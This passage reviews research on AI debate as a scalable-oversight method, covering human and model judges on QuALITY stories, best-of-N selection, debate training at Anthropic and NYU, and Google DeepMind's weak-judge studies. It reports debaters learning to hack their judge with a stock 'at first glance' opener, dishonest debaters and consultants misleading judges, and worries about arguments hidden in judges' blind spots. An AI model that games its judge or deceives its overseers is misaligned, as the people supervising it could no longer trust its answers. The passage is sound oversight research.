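None of the four studies trained debaters on the verdicts, though training was the long-term aim. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) collected arguments written by people, partly so that developers could later fine-tune models on them. Michael and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with a plan for debate training similar to the 2018 proposal. Under this plan, a model would judge in place of people, and people would keep correcting it.

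The plan had to wait for better language models, so the first experiments used people as debaters. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) said that only about nine months earlier, the best models could barely argue about a long story. Like OpenAI's experiments, these could test whether debates lead judges to the truth before anyone trained a model to debate.

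Bowman also considered using debate verdicts directly, to get reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. A small group of heavily trained judges might use debate as a last resort, for example to check whether some other method of making models truthful had worked.

In the 2018 theorem, a claim can stand because the opponent failed to refute it, and the judge never looks at most of the argument. Bowman instead wanted judges to check the evidence and logic themselves, and to stay at 50–50 if neither side had made a complete case, even if one side had clearly argued better. Such a judge might catch an error that both debaters missed. But the method fails on questions where even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any person to follow, and those are the questions the 2018 proposal was meant to reach.

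### Sandwiching

An oversight method can be tested only on questions whose answers someone can check. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed practising on a scaled-down version of the problem, with models that already surpass some people at some tasks. Researchers call this design *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who are less capable than the model at the task, use the oversight method to try to get good answers from it. Experts, who are more capable, take no part until they check the answers afterwards. If the non-experts reach expert level, there is some reason to hope that experts could use the same method on a model that surpasses them.

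In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues built a research programme on this idea. Non-experts apply an oversight method in an inner loop, and researchers revise the method in an outer loop before repeating the inner loop. The first experiment used about the simplest method possible, letting people chat with a language model to draw out what it knew. This worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two hard question-answering tasks. A more elaborate method such as debate therefore has to do better than an ordinary conversation with one model.

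### Stories the judge has not read

Sandwiching requires questions that some people can answer and others cannot. Recruiting physicists and non-physicists is expensive, and a judge who has learned some physics is no longer a non-expert. The debate studies instead used a cheaper kind of expertise, having read the story the questions were about.

The debate questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test with passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). People who had read the whole passage wrote and checked the questions. Annotators working under tight time limits could answer only half of them, which suggests that skimming and keyword searches are often not enough. In 2021, people scored 93.5% and the best baseline model scored 55.4%.

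Most of the debate experiments used science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, so general knowledge gave judges little help. The experimenters kept the correct answer and the most tempting of the three wrong ones. One question, for example, is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped a group of humans. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a debater can quote the ship's worries about "damaged" passengers and argue that only bounty hunters would care.

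This set-up creates an *information gap*: the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Like the hidden pixels in the MNIST experiment, the gap stands in for a difference in ability. It is easy to reproduce because any judge starts as a non-expert on each new story.

### Two null results

Parrish and colleagues did not hide the story completely. They hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork, who read each story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and whatever else their condition provided:

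- the story alone
- the story and both writers' quotations
- the story, the quotations and both writers' arguments

Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but those workers were no more or less accurate than the others. Whether judges had 60 or 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot tests.

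One possible explanation was that these were not really debates. Each writer had argued for an answer without seeing the other side's case, so nobody had exposed the weaknesses of the false argument. The group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten professional writers added a rebuttal to each of the earlier arguments. The researchers also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and allowed them five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain. Under one scoring rule it paid to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure, and under a stricter one unless they were 75% sure. These are the results after both rounds:

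| What judges had besides the story | Scoring rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | Answer if 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments | Answer if 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | Answer if 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments | Answer if 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again did not help, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Poor writing was probably not the reason, since two annotators rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, with higher scores for those defending correct answers than for those defending wrong ones. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading-comprehension questions, but allowed that it might help with highly technical ones.

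### Debaters from the NYU debate team

Michael and colleagues used the same source of questions but changed most of the procedure. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters after each round, had to state a probability for each answer, and decided when to end the debate.

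The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who stopped immediately would score 0 if certain of the right answer and −1 at 50%. Confidence in a wrong answer lowered the score sharply. Without the penalty for extra rounds, a judge could have kept the debate going until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

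The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges from February to August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on NYU's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which consultants had twice as much space per turn as debaters. In two further conditions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the debaters or the consultant, but all the judges were still people.

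| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human debaters, debate beat consultancy by ten points, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter. Under the scoring rule, judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy average was worse than the score a judge would have received for declaring 50–50 at the start.

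Judges made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was hiding the decisive passage and the judge failed to get it out of them. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage. The mistakes in debates looked more avoidable. In 46% of them the honest debater had overlooked good evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides.

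Two judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them. According to a co-author who comments online as phone.spinning, the two were phone.spinning and Julian Michael, the lead author. phone.spinning guessed that more careful judging could raise debate's accuracy to at least 90%. That may be right, but these two had thought more about the procedure than anyone else, so they are not typical judges. Bowman called the 84% accuracy "somewhat reassuring and also somewhat worrying", because it followed months of intensive practice and judges still confidently chose the wrong answer 6% or 7% of the time.

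GPT-4's debates showed no such advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, against 3% for people. It was also a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they found it easier to spot a bad lie than to recognize the truth when it was argued unconvincingly. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate becomes more valuable as debaters become more skilled, since moving from GPT-4 to people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, but a comparison of only two kinds of debater is weak evidence for a trend. There were also so few GPT-4 sessions that the two-point gap between debate and consultancy has a margin of error of about twelve points either way, so the experiment could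 have missed a moderate benefit from debate.

The experiment was also imperfectly controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants changed over the months. If judges improve with practice, the later start would have favoured consultancy.

Obfuscated arguments, which the OpenAI team had been unable to overcome, were not a significant problem in the NYU debates. The two projects are hard to compare, because a question about a short story seldom needs a very long argument, and debaters at NYU could settle disputes by quoting the story. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy or given up on one too easily.

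### Language models as debaters

The next study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), replaced the human debaters with language models in every condition, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so that the judge read the same amount in either format. The software checked each quotation against the story and marked whether it matched.

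The human judges came from an annotation company. The researchers trained 30 and kept 21, selecting them for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the correct answers. In the main test, these judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. Language models also judged the debates. The strongest of them was GPT-4-Turbo itself, which did not have access to the story.

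| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% comes from the original QuALITY annotators on a slightly broader set of questions, so people who read the story would probably score higher on the questions used here. Even so, human judges who had never seen the story were nearly as accurate as people who had read it. The advantage of debate over consultancy was statistically significant for human judges both when they only read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048).

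Debate also gave judges a better idea of when they were right. When the researchers dropped every verdict on a finished debate in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. Combining several judges' verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 95–98%. For supervision, knowing which verdicts are reliable may matter more than average accuracy, since a supervisor can set doubtful cases aside.

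Model judges were less dependable. They preferred longer arguments, sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, and were overconfident. Khan and colleagues limited the word counts and ran each judgement in both orders to reduce these problems. According to Valentine, one of the lead authors, debate helped Claude 2.1, a weaker judge, only slightly and did not clearly help GPT-3.5.

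### From null to positive results

The four studies drew on the same collection of stories and questions, so the change in results probably comes from their design.

| Study | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | No benefit |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | All of it, with a five-minute limit | Quotations without arguments | No benefit |
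| Michael and colleagues | Student debaters and researchers | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | 84% against 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | 78% against 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Debaters' quotations | Consultancy | 88% against 78% |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their success. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also could not skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

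Later results count against two of these, suggesting that neither long debates nor questions from the judge are essential. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and their human judges were exactly as accurate when they read a finished debate as when they could intervene. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found its model judge equally accurate on one-turn and two-turn debates. People may need more rounds than models do, since nobody in a survey of Khan's judges reported usually deciding after the first round.

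Hiding the story from judges is a more likely explanation for the different results. In the two-turn study, judges who could search the story answered about 75% of the questions correctly without any arguments. That left less room for debate to improve their accuracy than when judges see only the question and start out close to guessing.

The change of baseline may matter just as much. Parrish's group tested whether arguments add anything to quotations that both sides have already chosen, while the later studies tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one. A second adviser could help even if arguments add nothing to the quotations, because an opponent may help mainly by producing the quotation that a lone adviser would leave out.

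An experiment in an appendix to Khan and colleagues' paper supports this reading. They gave the model judge only the debaters' quotations, only their arguments, or both. The judge did worst with arguments alone and much better with quotations alone than with both, because any free text gave the dishonest side more room to persuade. Parrish's workers had also done best with quotations alone. Khan's group kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read. They did not test quotations alone with human judges, so it is unknown how much of the 88% came from arguing.

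It is unclear why debates between models helped human judges in 2024 but not in 2023. Michael and colleagues suspected that they had not worked hard enough on GPT-4's prompt. Khan's group spent weeks on theirs, partly to stop the models from conceding when they had to defend a wrong answer. The judges, word limits and number of sessions also differed between the two studies. Khan's group also selected for more persuasive arguments, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because debate already beat consultancy in their first trial with human judges, which used an older GPT-4 without that selection.

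### Best-of-N and the persuasive debater

That selection method was *best-of-N*: sampling N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Khan and colleagues used it to find out what happens to judges as debaters become more persuasive. For each turn of a best-of-16 debater, they:

1. sampled 16 candidate arguments from the model;
2. checked the quotations in each;
3. showed each candidate to a second model, which had not read the story, alongside a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong");
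4. measured how likely that second model was to choose the debater's answer, and kept the candidate with the highest score.

In one case the debater had to argue that a story's narrator does not see a suspected conman called Gorb as a hero. Two of its candidate arguments had scores equivalent to probabilities of about 99.98% and 95.3%, so it used the first. The procedure doesn't use the correct answer, and it gives the honest and dishonest debaters the same help.

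The researchers ran a tournament between 20 debaters, which were four language models with various amounts of best-of-N and of a related method in which a critic suggests improvements to a draft. They calculated Elo ratings from the results, as in chess, where a player rated E₁ should beat a player rated E₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, so it should win about 69% of their debates.

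Higher-rated debaters were better at defending both true and false answers, but their advantage was larger for true ones. When copies of the same model debated each other on a new set of questions, judge accuracy rose with the model's rating. Irving and colleagues had called it an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. These results were some evidence that it is, at least on QuALITY, and that the advantage of honesty grows with skill. Consultants' judges, however, became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

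Much of the difference in rating came from which language model was debating, so the trend partly reflects differences in model capability. But accuracy also rose with N for the same model. Best-of-N worked better when the model choosing the arguments was also the final judge. It is less clear how far the ratings apply to human judges. As the trend would predict, they were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was about the same with both of those debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart.

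Best-of-N doesn't change a model's weights, and people disagreed about whether it predicts the effect of training. One objection was that choosing among a few samples is such weak optimization that the result may not carry over. Khan disagreed, calling best-of-N "a really good approximation of what happens under RL-finetuning", meaning reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts. Valentine thought best-of-N with the judge choosing was a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of reinforcement learning, but that real training could push the debaters much further.

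Valentine's version is easier to defend. Best-of-16 can select only from what the model already tends to write. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a trick that reliably fools the judge, the trick will appear in fewer than 2% of batches of sixteen. Reinforcement learning can make a rare success common once the model has produced it, and judge hacking usually develops this way. Best-of-N can therefore suggest the direction of early training, but it cannot rule out a later fall in judge accuracy.

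The first tests with trained debaters were encouraging for debate. Anthropic was already training debaters by the end of 2023 and saw judge accuracy improve. Michael (2024) reported in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that accuracy also rose with debater skill in his group's training experiments. The result for consultancy was less robust. Michael pointed out that the model judge in Khan's study had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and in a one-turn version of the later experiments judges became more accurate as consultants grew more skilled. He also noted that debate had made supervisors more accurate but had not yet achieved the goal of making the trained models more accurate.

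### Finding quotations or judging reasoning

The most serious objection to these studies is that the judges lacked only access to the story. They were roughly as intelligent as the debaters, so they mainly needed someone to show them the right passage. Someone supervising a more capable AI system might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning, and a method that is very good at finding quotations might not help with that at all.

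There is a fair amount of evidence that the judges' decisions depended mostly on quotations. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long texts, reuses some of the QuALITY questions and notes that most of them can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the story. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. When those judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, which happened in 67% of cases.

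Results without a hidden text were also discouraging. Before settling on QuALITY, Khan's group had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard tests. On nine of them, it was less accurate after judging the debates than when it answered directly or reasoned step by step. Debates between GPT-4 copies did not help the weaker Claude 2 either. On very hard science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case. The group chose QuALITY partly because debate worked there, so the 88% shows that debate can help but is a poor guide to how often it will. Google DeepMind's 2024 study with weaker model judges, which included tests without a hidden text, did not establish that debate helps in general.

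The amount of quotation alone cannot explain debate's advantage over consultancy at NYU, where human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters only 3.5%. Judges did better with less text because an opponent had helped to choose it and had challenged what the other side said about it. Picking out the one passage that refutes a claim is part of debate as Irving and colleagues imagined it. But there was still no positive result for the step-by-step narrowing in the prime-counting example, which the MNIST game had also left untested.

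The researchers mostly accepted the criticism. Michael and colleagues write that they studied only a limited kind of expertise gap and are unsure how far their result extends to differences in reasoning. They defend hidden text as closer to the real problem than a time limit, since the supervisor of a very knowledgeable system will also depend on what the system reveals. Bowman added in his talk that if a debate about a story lasts long enough, the debaters end up quoting all of it, and the judge can ignore their arguments and read the story. For this reason, Bowman's colleagues at NYU wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that scientists from other fields mostly get wrong even after searching the web for half an hour or more. At the time of the talk, no model was good enough to debate these questions.

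Khan and colleagues add that their result depends on the judge being able to trust the quotations. Without the checking software, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer is true. They expect debates on other subjects to need an equivalent to verified quotations, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. They also warn that the results may not hold for a model that is trying to deceive, because their debaters had been trained with RLHF, which makes models inclined to be honest.

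Valentine agreed that QuALITY is narrow but did not think the failures elsewhere were strong evidence against debate, because the group had spent only a few weeks on those attempts and trained no models. In his view, the models of the time were too close in ability. Anything much weaker than GPT-4 could not judge a debate, and GPT-4 had no stronger model to supervise. He proposed that once GPT-5 existed, researchers should have it debate before a GPT-4 judge, with no hidden text, on tasks where GPT-5 alone does much better than GPT-4 alone. If the debates did not improve GPT-4's answers, he would change his mind and count the result against debate.

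## The first trained language-model debaters and the switch to model judges

Researchers returned to training before the studies with human judges had ended. In 2023, the year NYU's students debated science-fiction stories, Samuel Bowman and Anthropic researcher Tamera Lanham drafted an agenda for training language models to debate with reinforcement learning. They planned to use mainly human judges, but the experiments that followed mostly used other language models as judges.

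### The NYU and Anthropic agenda

In the agenda that Radhakrishnan (2023) outlines in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question. The judge trains at the same time as the debaters, on questions whose answers the experimenters know. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described a human judge who learns from being told which verdicts were right. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A earns a small reward and the debater for B a small penalty.

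OpenAI's team had added one rule after another to keep its debaters on a single disputed claim, but Bowman and Lanham prescribed no structure. In their design, a debate is one linear transcript, and its norms emerge as the debaters learn what convinces the judge and the judge learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts. Bowman and Lanham expected this to make debate less brittle, but also expected some questions to take enormous resources to settle. They hoped that letting judges leave a debate undecided would reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments.

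The plan assumed that judges could practise on questions with known answers and then judge much harder and less familiar subjects, which Bowman called a big open question. It also assumed that practice could cure people's blind spots. An audience member suggested that debaters would learn to hide their errors in those blind spots. Bowman suspected that a careful judge would eventually stop falling for any fallacy that opponents kept pointing out, but said that if some flaws in human reasoning run too deep for that, "none of this works". Experiments with model judges can test how well judging skill carries over to new subjects, but they cannot show which errors people are unable to unlearn.

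### Anthropic trains Claude 2 to debate

Ansh Radhakrishnan ran experiments at Anthropic to test whether models at the level of Claude 2, the company's 2023 model, were good enough for debate research. Earlier attempts there had gone badly because the models ignored their opponents and lost track of the argument over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore reduced the debate to one argument per side, and each debater wrote without seeing the other's argument. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge, a fine-tuned Claude 2, could not read the stories they were about.

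One step of training worked like this:

1. The debater model writes an argument for each of the two answers.
2. The judge reads both arguments and gives each answer a score, from which its probabilities follow.
3. The argument for the higher-scoring answer earns the difference between the scores, and the other argument loses the same amount.
4. Reinforcement learning makes arguments like the winner more likely and arguments like the loser less likely.
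5. On some of the questions, the judge also trains to predict the correct answer.

If the judge considers one answer 75% likely, for example, the difference between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1.

The first runs omitted step 5, and the debater soon learned to exploit a weakness in the judge. It opened its arguments for wrong answers with a stock phrase, conceding that the other answer might look right "at first glance" but claiming that a closer look supported its own. The judge tended to favour arguments that opened this way. Training the judge alongside the debater made the phrase ineffective, but Radhakrishnan expected judge hacking to remain a danger.

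After 50 training steps, judge accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%, although it had trained on the same questions. The debaters also gained about 100 Elo points, enough to win roughly 64% of debates against their untrained versions. Bowman took this as evidence that the system as a whole gets better at finding the truth even as the dishonest debater gets more effective.

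Each of the three accuracy figures Radhakrishnan reports is for a different version of the judge, averaged over debaters of every strength, so the gain shows only that the judge learned. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the accuracy of any one judge. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability might explain this. But the effect of stronger debaters matters most for debate training, because on questions that nobody can answer there are no correct answers to train the judge on. Radhakrishnan proposed the right follow-up, freezing a trained judge and testing on a new kind of task whether further training of the debaters alone would make the verdicts more accurate.

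### NYU trains debaters against a fixed judge

The NYU group kept working with human judges in 2024. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes two pilots in which people who had never programmed had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, while models argued for the answers. The group dropped the project, mainly because it could not get GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Debate training might help models do this, since it rewards them for defending whichever side they are given.

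Members of the same group were already training debaters. In September 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael published *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. The model first learned the debate format by imitating debates from the earlier human-judged studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

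Arnesen and colleagues built the judge from GPT-4-Turbo. Before fine-tuning, the model was overconfident, and in consultancy it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the same two studies. They then measured its confidence by the probability it gave to each debater's name, which was more reliable than the percentage it wrote down. The judge stayed fixed while the debaters trained, and it was never trained on their debates.

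To train the debaters, they adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which is simpler to run than standard reinforcement learning. DPO takes two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other, without letting the model drift far from its starting point. This doesn't quite fit debate. The verdict comes only after several speeches, and a mark for the better output doesn't record how much better it was. The NYU version deals with both problems:

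1. Pick one of the two debaters as the target.
2. Each time the target speaks, sample two speeches instead of one, and continue the debate separately from each. With two turns, this produces four endings.
3. Have the judge state its confidence in the target's answer at each ending.
4. Give each speech a reward equal to the average confidence over the endings that follow from it.
5. Turn the difference between the rewards of two alternative speeches, r₀ and r₁, into a target preference, σ(γ(r₀ − r₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and γ is a constant, set to 7 for debate.
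6. Adjust the model until its own preference between the speeches is close to the target.

The model's own preference for speech y₀ over speech y₁ is σ(β[log(π(y₀)/π′(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π′(y₁))]). Here π is the probability the model now gives a speech, π′ is the probability it gave before this training, and β controls how far the new probabilities may move from the old ones.

Suppose one opening speech leads to endings where the judge is 70% and 60% confident, and the alternative leads to 50% and 40%. The rewards are 0.65 and 0.45, and the target preference is σ(1.4), or about 80%. If the rewards differed by only 0.02, the target would be about 53%, and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair, whereas ordinary DPO would treat both cases as clear wins.

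The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated transcripts. When copies of the same model debated each other, judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the imitator (*p* < 10⁻⁶). The judge had not changed, so the improvement came from the debaters. Anthropic's experiment had been unable to show this. Nobody told the debaters which answers were correct during the DPO training. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but their judges became no more accurate.

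The different forms of consultancy help to explain why debate did better. These are the averages over all stages of training:

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side in a separate session, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
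| Debate | Both sides together, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Letting the judge hear both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. The other two points come from everything specific to debate, including the debaters' training against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation, on which the 2018 proposal relied, influenced the judge, because one-turn debates worked as well as two-turn debates.

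Training against an opponent changed how the models argued. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as the imitator. The trained consultant quoted less, though this result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated its first. The researchers also showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a judge. The correlation between win rates under the two judges was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently, the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge, while the debaters had learned more general skills.

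This was a small success for debate training. The debaters were much weaker models than their judge, and their only advantage was that they could read the story. They also argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training makes a model more likely to give the right answer.

### Nine kinds of question at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had meanwhile tested debates in which the judge lacked ability rather than information. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues published the results in July 2024 in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater without training it to debate. The judges were all models rather than humans, and included three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B) and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

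Debate beat consultancy across the board when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. The harder comparison was with a judge that simply answered the question alone:

| Type of task | Question sets | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY; BoolQ (Wikipedia articles); GPQA science questions with an expert's explanation that only the debaters see | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B |
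| No hidden text | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (school mathematics); PrOntoQA (logic puzzles); TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods); GPQA without the explanation | Worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Text and images | MMMU (college subjects) | No clear difference for Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images |

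Even on the tasks with hidden text, every judge did better when given the text than when given a debate about it. On the tasks without hidden text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. With GPT-3.5 or Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, debate helped slightly or not at all.

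The team also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly, all from two of the sets without hidden text. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge could not recognize the refutation and so did not use it.

One possible reason is that developers train models to answer questions and seldom to judge debates. The team suggested fine-tuning judges for the task, as Anthropic had already done and NYU was doing. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference, perhaps because weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Judges were no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one. Using the most persuasive of four drafts for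 each debater's argument made debaters win more often but did not clearly make judges more accurate. The team took this as a mildly bad sign for training, because this kind of selection, called best-of-N, is supposed to imitate training. Judge accuracy rose somewhat with debater strength on the hidden-text tasks but showed little trend on the other text tasks.

### When the debater chooses its side

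In training, a model would usually defend the answer it would give by itself, so debates with assigned sides imitate training poorly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore introduced *open debate*, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for its own answer and its opponent has to argue for the other. The team reused its existing debates, treating as protagonist whichever debater had defended the model's own choice. That choice was correct for 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of those without hidden text and 71% of those with images.

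In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. A judge that accepts every choice scores 88% on the hidden-text questions, but its verdicts would be useless as a training signal because they would reward wrong answers exactly as they reward right ones. Training needs a judge that accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones.

Open debate made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were less accurate overall with open debate than with open consultancy, so consultancy would serve someone who only wanted answers to those questions better. But the team argued that noticing the stronger model's errors is probably more important for training, and debate had a clear advantage there. This result is more encouraging for debate training than the averages in the table,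 although the models had never been trained to debate.

### What model judges made possible, and what they left untested

The DeepMind team chose model judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. The human-judged study at NYU produced 413 sessions in about half a year, while DeepMind's study made about five million calls to language models. Arnesen and colleagues' training had two rounds, each needing about 10,000 verdicts (four endings for each side of 1,252 questions). At the pace of the NYU sessions, human judges would have taken more than a decade to complete one round.

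Model judges also allow cleaner experiments. Human judges get better with practice, but researchers can keep a model judge fixed and change only the debaters. They can also swap in a weaker judge to see how much less capable than the debaters a judge can be while debate still works.

However, these experiments replaced human judges in different ways. NYU's judge imitated human verdicts, much like the model that Irving and colleagues planned in 2018 to use for most training debates. Anthropic's judge learned from correct answers. DeepMind's judges were models with no special training, so the results show what weak models can do with a debate but give only limited evidence of what people could do.

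A person might have followed the refutations that Gemini missed, so the disappointing results without hidden text are not strong evidence against debate with human judges. But a person might also be misled by arguments that no model finds convincing. NYU's test with GPT-4o showed that the debaters' skill carried over to a second model from the same company, but did not show that it would carry over to people. Models also have their own biases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and wondered whether models favour arguments from their own model family.

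Researchers disagreed about how far to rely on model judges. Bowman's slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* call them a likely good proxy for people during training. For DeepMind's team, model judges were mainly a way to do research faster, as a member explained in the discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a summary of the team's work. The team still imagined using human judges to align a real system, and would want far more validation before leaving that to models. Michael thought models were not very good at either judging or debating. He expected debate to need many people in the loop, and as much investment as companies already put into RLHF.

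The cautious view seems right. Experiments with a model judge can reveal problems in training, such as the "at first glance" trick, and rule out set-ups that fail even under convenient conditions. A set-up that succeeds with a model judge still needs to be tested with people, and direct comparisons of human and model judges came only later.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

DeepMind's results left open whether debate fails without hidden text or whether the models of 2024 were too weak to benefit. In 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal's *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported a test close to the one Valentine had proposed. It used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%.

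In their version, a proposer solves the problem and a critic decides whether to agree. Both then defend their positions, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, has no critic. The debaters were not trained on the results.

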